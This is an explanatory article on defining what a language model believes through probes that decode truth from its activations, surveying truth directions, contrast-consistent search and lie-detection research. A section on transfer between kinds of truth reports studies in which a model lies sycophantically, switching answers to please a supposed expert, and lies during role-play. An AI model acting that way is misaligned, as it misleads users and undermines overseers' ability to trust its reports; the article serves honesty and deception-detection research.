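# Defining What a Neural Network Believes by What Can Be Decoded from It

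## Belief, honesty and the form of a decoding definition

Under a decoding definition of belief, a neural network believes a proposition if a separate function, called a decoder or probe, can tell from the network's internal state whether the proposition is true. The idea comes from probing, in which researchers train small classifiers on a network's internal state to find out what information that state carries. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and it draws about equally on machine learning and the philosophy of mind.

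Much of the interest in such definitions comes from questions about honesty. An honest speaker says what they believe, which may differ from what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. If a model says that China built the Great Wall mainly as a symbol, historians can settle whether that is true, but we need to know what the model believes to tell whether it is lying.

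Developers often cannot tell whether an AI is honest by checking its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs, and gives the example of a weather-reporting AI. The AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and is asked whether the sun was shining. The developers want its best guess, but they have no measurement of sunshine either, so they cannot directly reward it for giving one.

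*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same problem in practice in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a lie detector requires examples that someone can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and those labels depend on claims about what the model believed. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed its belief. They argue that for current models such claims are difficult to make at best, and that the question of what the model believed may have no determinate answer.

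Checking whether a network is honest requires a definition of belief that anyone can apply to an actual network. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a model's belief as whatever it answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A decoding definition instead identifies belief by what can be decoded from the network's internal state.

### Activations and probes

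A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

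Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence, and probes for truth usually take that activation as input. Activations change with each input, unlike the weights, which are the numbers that govern the processing and stay fixed after training.

A next-token predictor does not output judgments about what is true, and some critics infer that it has no beliefs. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Tracking what is true may help a model predict text, much as it helped humans survive, and whether any given model tracks truth is an empirical question.

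To train a probe, researchers take a list of statements labeled true or false, run each statement through the model, and save the activation it produces at a chosen layer. They then fit a classifier, the probe, that predicts the label from the activation without access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim they are contemplating.

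A simplified illustration uses activations with two dimensions instead of thousands, so each statement is a dot on a plane. If the dots for true statements lie mostly on one side and the dots for false ones on the other, an arrow from the false cluster to the true one marks a truth direction, and a probe can measure how far along it a new dot lies. If the dots are thoroughly mixed, a probe that draws a straight boundary does little better than guessing. In real models, probes have found good separation on simple factual statements.

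### Three accounts of belief

Whether any of this bears on belief depends on what belief is. On the representational account, believing something means having a representation with that content in one's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and mentions it to a daughter when a video about molluscs reminds Kai of it. Besides being stored, the representation must play the role characteristic of belief, which includes being available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants.

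Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. If an alien named Rudolfo stepped out of a spacecraft and became a tax lawyer and football fan, it would seem natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knew what went on inside his head. A standard objection is that people who share a belief can behave very differently. For example, people who expect rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think umbrellas help.

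Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, explain belief in terms of the practice of attributing it. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions. On this view, she believes that a hurricane may be coming if attributing that belief to her, along with others, reveals the pattern in her behaviour. Both philosophers accept that incompatible interpretations may fit a subject's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which one is right.

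Of these accounts, only the representational one makes a network's internal states part of what it is for the network to believe something. For a dispositionalist or an interpretationist, an activation is at most a clue to how the system would behave. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the question is easier for the representationalist, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence from its behaviour. The usual behavioural tools do not transfer well to language models. If a person is offered a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, their choice shows which they think is more likely, but a language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about one.

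A decoding definition is still partly interpretationist, because somebody has to choose the decoder. Two decoders that agree on every known case may disagree on a new one, so the indeterminacy that Dennett and Davidson found in interpreting behaviour can also arise in interpreting activations.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, a standing belief would be in the weights, while activations would hold only the judgements active as the network processes an input, so a definition based on decoding activations would capture only those judgements. Chalmers also suggests speaking of generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, in the sense in which a thermostat represents the temperature. On that reading, a decoding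 definition can be used without settling whether language models have minds.

### The general form

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, supplies most of the formal apparatus. Cut the network at some point. The part upstream of the cut turns an input s into an activation h(s), a vector of d numbers, and the part downstream turns h(s) into the output. A probe is a function from activations to probabilities over a set of labels. With the labels "true" and "false", one number is enough: the probability of "true". To state a decoding definition, fix the following:

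- a network, with its weights;
- a site, meaning a layer and a token position, which gives an activation h(s) for every input s;
- a decoder family V, a set of functions g from activations to numbers between 0 and 1;
- reference labels and a data distribution D, so that each input drawn from D comes with a label y, equal to 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false;
- a threshold τ, greater than ½ and less than 1.

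Let g* be the member of V with the lowest average value on D of the loss

−y log g(h(s)) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(h(s))).

This quantity, the cross-entropy, is close to zero when the decoder gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as the decoder becomes confident in the wrong one. Then, for an input s that presents the proposition p:

**The network believes p on input s if and only if g\*(h(s)) ≥ τ.**

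A score of 1 − τ or less can count as disbelief, and a score between 1 − τ and τ as no opinion. The definition also needs a minimum standard for probes, because even a family of bad probes has a best member, and the definition would still use that probe's scores to assign beliefs. Harding sets such a standard by calling a probe successful only if its average loss on inputs not used to train it is below a set level.

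The definer chooses everything on the list after the network, and these choices can change which beliefs the definition attributes to the same network. In the plane of dots, suppose that the first coordinate tracks whether a statement is true and the second whether most people believe it, and that the two always agree in the training data. True statements then cluster around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1). A true statement that few people believe might have its activation at (1, −1). A decoder that uses only the first coordinate scores this statement as true, while one that uses only the second scores it as false, although both were perfect on the training data. A linear decoder that weights the coordinates equally gives it exactly ½, which doesn't classify it as either true or false.

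Adding a few true but unpopular statements to the labelled examples would help by tilting the fitted decoder towards the first coordinate. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this would fully solve the problem. The labels have to be correct, so the training statements have to be settled and unambiguous, and for such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and accepted by most Westerners. The training set cannot include claims about free will or the economy in 2050, which are the claims on which people would most like to know what a model thinks.

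The choice of site also matters. If a model computes a verdict only in its later layers, the verdict can't be decoded from a site in an early layer. Raising τ excludes weak beliefs. And since the definition attributes belief on an input, a model may believe p after one prompt and not after another. This fits the suspicion of Smith and colleagues that prompts sometimes alter beliefs, but is harder to reconcile with the ordinary idea that a believer keeps the same opinions from one conversation to the next.

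### Evidence of belief and what belief consists in

When researchers say that a probe has found a model's beliefs, they may mean that the probe's success is evidence that the model has those beliefs, or that having them consists in the success of such a probe. Philosophers make the same distinction about behaviour. Acting as though p were true is good evidence of believing p, but only dispositionalists say that there is nothing more to believing it.

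An example from Goldstein and Levinstein shows how much the claims differ. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Suppose that the activations record only the sequence of moves, and that the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe would then compute the board from the moves, and its answers would be correct even if the network didn't represent the board.

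Someone who treats probes as evidence can accept that the probe misled them, and a further experiment can show that it did. They can change the activation so that the probe decodes a white square where it had decoded a black one, then check whether the model's moves change accordingly. In the actual Othello-GPT the moves did change, as Chalmers notes, which makes a stronger case than the probe's accuracy alone. But if belief consists in decodability and the family V includes the rule-learning probe, there is no error to discover. On that definition, the network believes that the square is black because a member of V decodes it as black, and the experiment is irrelevant. The two views also differ if a network stores truth in a form that no linear function can extract. A researcher using linear probes as evidence would have missed the network's beliefs, but on a definition with a linear V the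 network would have none.

The stronger claim is appealing because it gives us something to check. A specification of honesty needs a condition that is true or false of a given network on a given input, and "the probe is some evidence of belief" is not such a condition. But under the stronger claim, changing V changes what the network believes. Anyone who wants a definition but finds this unacceptable has to add conditions that tie the decoder's output to the network.

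### The proposed conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for a representation in a language model to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded verdicts are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the verdicts respect logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** one decoding scheme works across different subject matters.
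- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way proper to belief, when it produces its output.

Harding asks a more general question, when a pattern of activations represents some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and gives three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
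- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Neither list is a strict definition. Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and declines to treat them as necessary and sufficient, while Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions come in degrees, so a representation can be more or less belief-like. Both lists include use, and Harding's information criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out misrepresentation, arguing that it is redundant because anything that can mark claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects that criterion, and objects that Harding's scheme makes representation relative to a task and therefore less general. The objection has some force for belief, which is supposed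 to inform whatever a model is doing. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs would look quite different. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore find use much harder to test for belief than for grammatical number.

The conditions also differ in how much meeting them shows about the network. Accuracy and coherence test a decoder's outputs, and the rule-learning Othello probe would pass both. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as pragmatic and dependent on the methods available, so a model that fails it now could meet it once better tools exist, even if its weights have not changed. Use is the condition that the imagined Othello-GPT fails, because its moves do not depend on any representation of the board.

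## Linear probes and truth directions

Most evidence about decoding truth from language models comes from linear probes, which multiply each number in an activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. A decoding definition that uses linear probes takes V to be the set of all such classifiers. A probe's weights form a vector with one entry for each number in the activation, and if the probe separates true statements from false ones, that vector gives a truth direction. For the definition to cover everything a network believes, the same direction has to separate true from false statements about cities, arithmetic and ethics.

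### Building a truth probe

Researchers save the last-token activation of each labelled statement, then subtract the average activation from each one so that the activations are centred on zero.

Logistic regression looks for a weight vector w that predicts the labels well in the formula

p(true | h) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is a centred activation and w · h is the weighted sum. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes ½, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the cross-entropy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses 1,000 steps on 70% of its statements and keeps the other 30% for testing.

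A simpler method needs no fitting. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with p(true | h) = σ(θ · h).

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations. It adds (2, 0) for a true statement and (−2, 0) for a false one, and (1, 1) for a long statement and (−1, −1) for a short one. The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is θ = (4, 0). Logistic regression, run for long enough, approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is w = (1, −1).

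| Statement | Activation | w · h | θ · h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, long | (3, 1) | 2 | 12 |
| True, short | (1, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| False, long | (−1, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| False, short | (−3, −1) | −2 | −12 |
| False, extremely long (new) | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |

Both probes classify the four training statements perfectly. On the new statement, logistic regression gives a probability of 0.12 and the difference of means gives 0.98. With a threshold τ of 0.8, the network disbelieves the statement according to the first probe and believes it according to the second.

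Logistic regression classifies this case correctly because its direction, w, is perpendicular to (1, 1) and so ignores length. But θ points along the direction in which the network stores truth. Adding θ to the long false statement gives (3, 1), the activation of the long true one, while moving along w would also change the length. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a similar example to argue for the difference of means for finding the direction itself. To classify statements that resemble the training data, they correct the score to σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each class. In the example, this correction would tilt θ towards w.

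Defining belief by the best decoder in V is complicated when a linear probe can separate the training data perfectly, because no best decoder then exists. Doubling w always makes every correct classification more confident and lowers the loss further. Researchers usually penalise large weights to avoid this, but the strength of the penalty affects how extreme the probabilities are, and so which statements pass the threshold.

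### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some record of whether statements are true to predict text well. The text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe this as a misconception, while the text after the true version is more likely to discuss the other planets. They compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, the entry for hydrogen gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the 1 with another element's number makes the statement false. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so their decoder family was wider than the linear one.

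They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't do well by memorising facts. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on which of the two language models they used. With OPT-6.7b, the weaker one, accuracy at the best layer was 61% on animals and 81% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with input from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that the classifier was not supplying the knowledge.

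These datasets contained few negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief, rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA-30b. They tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, it was right 81% to 83% of the time on ordinary scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated ones. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the probes were to some extent classifying negated sentences as if the negation weren't there.

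Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes' accuracy on negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably detected some feature that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and written in the style of Wikipedia.

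The test shows that a decoder can be accurate on unfamiliar topics and still not track truth. It is weaker evidence about what the network represents, because it used activations from only the last nine of the model's 60 layers and a classifier far more flexible than a linear probe.

### Truth and association

Marks and Tegmark investigated whether a network has one representation of truth for many kinds of statement. They used fixed templates to write simple statements, including locations of cities, translations of Spanish words and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and added negated versions. They then trained linear probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, using three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model.

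In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Surface features cannot easily explain this result, because the two kinds of statement share little vocabulary. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, grouped the comparisons by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction.

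A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect probability, because a language model is trained to predict likely text and true sentences are often likely. To test this, researchers trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. Those probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where they conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most likely is France, which makes the sentence false. So the models' activations carry information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

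Negation also showed how a second feature could mislead a probe. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a network may represent that association whether or not the word "not" stands between them. Write t = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In simple statements about cities, the association is present when t and p have the same sign. Suppose the relevant part of the activation is

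h = tG + tpP,

where G is a direction for truth and P is a perpendicular direction for association. Plain statements then separate along G + P and negated ones along G − P. A probe trained on plain statements has the direction G + P, and its score for a negated statement is

(G + P) · t(G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²).

If P is longer than G, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If they are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is no better than chance. If G is longer, it labels them correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model showed all three patterns. In its early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they were aligned.

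In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that networks generally have a two-dimensional truth subspace, with one direction for truth and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated. They found it in LLaMA and Gemma models and built a probe that estimates the two directions separately. They report that the probe is 94% accurate on simple statements and detects 95% of more complex lies that a model tells after some preliminary context, where ordinary logistic regression detects 79%. When a reader asked whether the truth direction was an elementary feature of the network or a combination of others, the reply was that the experiments could not rule out a combination.

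### Early layers and middle layers

More recent papers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A value of 0 means that the probe separates the two classes perfectly but gives the false statements the higher scores.

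AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gave every true statement 0.3 and every false one 0.2 would have an AUROC of 1, but under a decoding definition with τ above ½, the network would count as believing none of the statements. A high AUROC therefore shows that a direction carries information about truth, but not that the probe's probabilities are suitable for comparing with a threshold.

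Poulis and colleagues used AUROC to follow truth directions through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, and it handled both kinds only in the middle layers.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%, so P was longer than G. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. A decoding definition that uses layer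 7 activations would therefore attribute the wrong beliefs about negated statements, even though it is nearly always right about plain ones.

### The uniformity condition

These results bear on uniformity, the condition that one decoding scheme should work across subject matters. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a network as using different schemes if it flipped the sign for some subjects, even if it stored truth in the same dimension for all of them.

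Their justification is practical. Training labels have to come from settled questions, so a probe can reveal what a network believes about open questions only if the network represents truth the same way for both. They say a network that tracked truth in different ways for different kinds of questions would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief.

The scheme can use different layers for different statements. Suppose simple claims were readable at an early layer and complicated ones at a later layer. Anyone who knew the rule for choosing the layer could apply it to new statements, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as high uniformity. This seems reasonable, but the rule can't depend on the labels. If researchers pick the layer for each subject by checking where a probe agrees with the labels, they have no way to choose a layer for subjects without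 labels.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of uniformity, reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaging the activations over all the tokens of the model's reply instead of using only the last. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

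They also tested sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie and compared these cases with ones in which the model kept its original answer. Probes trained on the five truth types scored close to chance on this dataset.

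Whether that is a failure of uniformity depends on what the model believed after the introduction. If it still believed its first answer, the probe missed a lie. If the expert had changed the model's mind, the model believed both the answers it switched to and the answers it kept, and even a perfect belief probe could not tell them apart. Ying and colleagues treat the model's answer without the introduction as its true belief. They found that the model switched more often when it was less confident, which is compatible with both explanations.

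A third dataset separated truth from what the user expects. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the researchers labelled a true statement as a lie because it broke with the request, which they call expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary truth types. If it had only learned to detect truth from reversed labels, its AUROC would have been near 0, so it seems to have relied partly on truth, with the sign reversed, and partly on something else.

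In the opposite direction, probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying. If they had still detected the literal truth of each statement, their AUROC on these labels should also have been near 0. The instruction to pretend therefore seems to disrupt what the probes detect, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a model believes during role-play.

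Probes can also fail to generalize when nobody is lying. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the activations did carry information about the longer lists, but the probe trained on short lists could not detect it. The researchers suspect that the model compares two facts when there are two cities but has to count when there are five, though they note that longer lists also make the sentences longer.

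How uniform the truth direction is depends on the prompt as well as on the layer. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements, and probes trained on the bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers. But adding an instruction helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic, which carried over only weakly to simple facts without one and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

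In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate the kinds of change that such tests often mix. They trained probes on answers to medical exam questions in four models. The AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties and by about 0.10 on questions rewritten in other styles, including doctors' shorthand and internet slang. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions, and differences in question format did not explain those two drops.

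This is fairly good evidence of uniformity as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, since subject matter made the least difference. But it also suggests that the probes were partly relying on features of the dataset. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly argues that truth probes rely on superficial resemblance to their training data. The probabilities were also badly miscalibrated, so even a probe that ranked answers well would be a poor guide to which ones passed a threshold.

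### Probes trained on every domain

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, including both kinds of lying, and it did well on every one. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain had missed it. A probe learns whatever features help on its training data, which may be a mixture of general and domain-specific ones, so its failure on other domains doesn't rule out a general direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had drawn a similarly optimistic conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* after training on more than 40 datasets.

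However, a probe can succeed on every training domain even if the network doesn't use a single direction for truth. A network could store truth about cities along (1, 0, 0), truth about sums along (0, 1, 0) and truth about ethics along (0, 0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would then give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1 in all three domains, but its direction would be a product of the training set. If the network stored truth about medicine along a fourth dimension, that probe would score every medical statement 0.

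Testing on a domain left out of training can tell the two cases apart. In the imaginary network, a probe trained on cities would do no better than chance on sums. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five truth types did well on the other four, so the network seems to represent something that all five share. The evidence is much weaker for sycophantic lying, where a probe trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of only 0.62. The figure was 0.74 in the base version of the model, before it was trained further into a chatbot. Ying and colleagues suggest that this further training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods.

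They also looked for directions at different levels of generality by finding one, removing it from the activations and training a new probe on what was left. This gave five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked well across all the domains, and then others that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. They conclude that networks have truth directions across a spectrum of generality. This makes it harder to choose the decoder for a decoding definition, because several perpendicular directions do well on the training data but could disagree about a new statement.

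How much two truth directions differ is not obvious from the angle between them. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle was a mediocre predictor of whether a probe would transfer. A better measure was

wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √((wₐᵀ Σ wₐ)(w_bᵀ Σ w_b)),

where wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer performance, against 56% for the ordinary measure. The strength of the relationship is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will usually rank statements accurately too.

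Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports another case in which the angle is misleading. Further training rotated the probe direction for harmful requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but probes trained on the original models worked almost as well on their successors. Two directions can thus be far apart and produce nearly the same classifications if activations rarely vary in the dimensions where the directions differ.

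Theory also gives a reason to expect some general truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Whether one statement was true or false therefore helped the network predict the next. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions. The researchers found evidence of the same pattern in existing language models. Their account makes it more plausible that probes find a feature learned in training, but it covers only one simple way such a feature could arise and does not show that the feature extends to every domain.

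Even a direction that worked in every domain might not represent what the network itself believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions but contradict them, and the uncle buys shares according to his own opinions. Likewise, if a network believed the opposite of the truth, a probe trained on correct labels would reverse the network's beliefs, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal the reversal.

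## Coherence as a source and a test of belief

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed looking for a truth direction without labels, to avoid building human judgements of truth into the probe. They relied on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a language model to have this structure.

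Contrast-consistent search (CCS) keeps the network, the site and the decoder family from the decoding definition, but changes how the best decoder is chosen. It picks the decoder whose verdicts are most consistent with each other, without using reference labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Run both texts through the network and save the last-token activations. The most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training lowers the average over all questions of

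(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of them is zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
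| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If training used only the consistency term, a probe could score perfectly by outputting ½ for every text. The confidence term rules out this degenerate solution, but a probe that labeled every text false would satisfy the confidence term alone. The consistency term rules out that probe.

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so CCS can separate the texts into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings in their evaluations and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe never scores below 50%. They note that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. Suppose a network treats A as true and B as false, and so treats "A and B" as false. Swapping the probe's answers would make A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is impossible.

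Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for reading the answer from the models' output probabilities and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This was the most encouraging result for finding out what a model believes when its answers are wrong.

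Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a CCS probe lowers its loss by moving its probabilities for a statement and its negation from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the network is. They conclude that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model believes, not how strongly. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless interprets the CCS score as the model's internal estimate of a statement's truth. If a decoding definition used the score this way, an undecided network would look convinced, and almost every statement would score above the threshold τ or below 1 − τ.

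### Probes that detected negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA-30b with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe at the model's last layer gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss. The probe at an earlier layer had learned some other feature that was also unrelated to truth.

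Subtracting the group averages should have hidden the negations from the probes, but the probes in the reported results had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can tell two groups apart even when their averages coincide. Linear CCS probes have done much better on similar material. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) report 99% accuracy for Llama-2-7b on simple statements about cities, but only 54% on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. CCS therefore sometimes finds truth, but its loss doesn't show when it has found something else.

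### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this is a general problem. Questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, for instance by whether they contain an even number of letters. If h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the lowest possible CCS loss, zero, because its two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero. This probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with h = 1.

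Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any CCS probe and any chosen set of answers, the proof replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with those answers. The consistency term, (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², is unchanged. The confidence term is also unchanged, once it is corrected to reward probabilities near 1 as well as near 0. The new probe therefore has the same loss and gives the chosen answers.

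The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on the decoder family, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. These probes were linear, and the same word appears in both halves of a pair, so a direction for "Banana" alone would give both halves the same score. The activations must therefore have contained a direction for the combination of the added word and the answer.

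In another experiment, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third prompt never stated Alice's view of the case being tested, but showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would have about companies and correctly about other topics.

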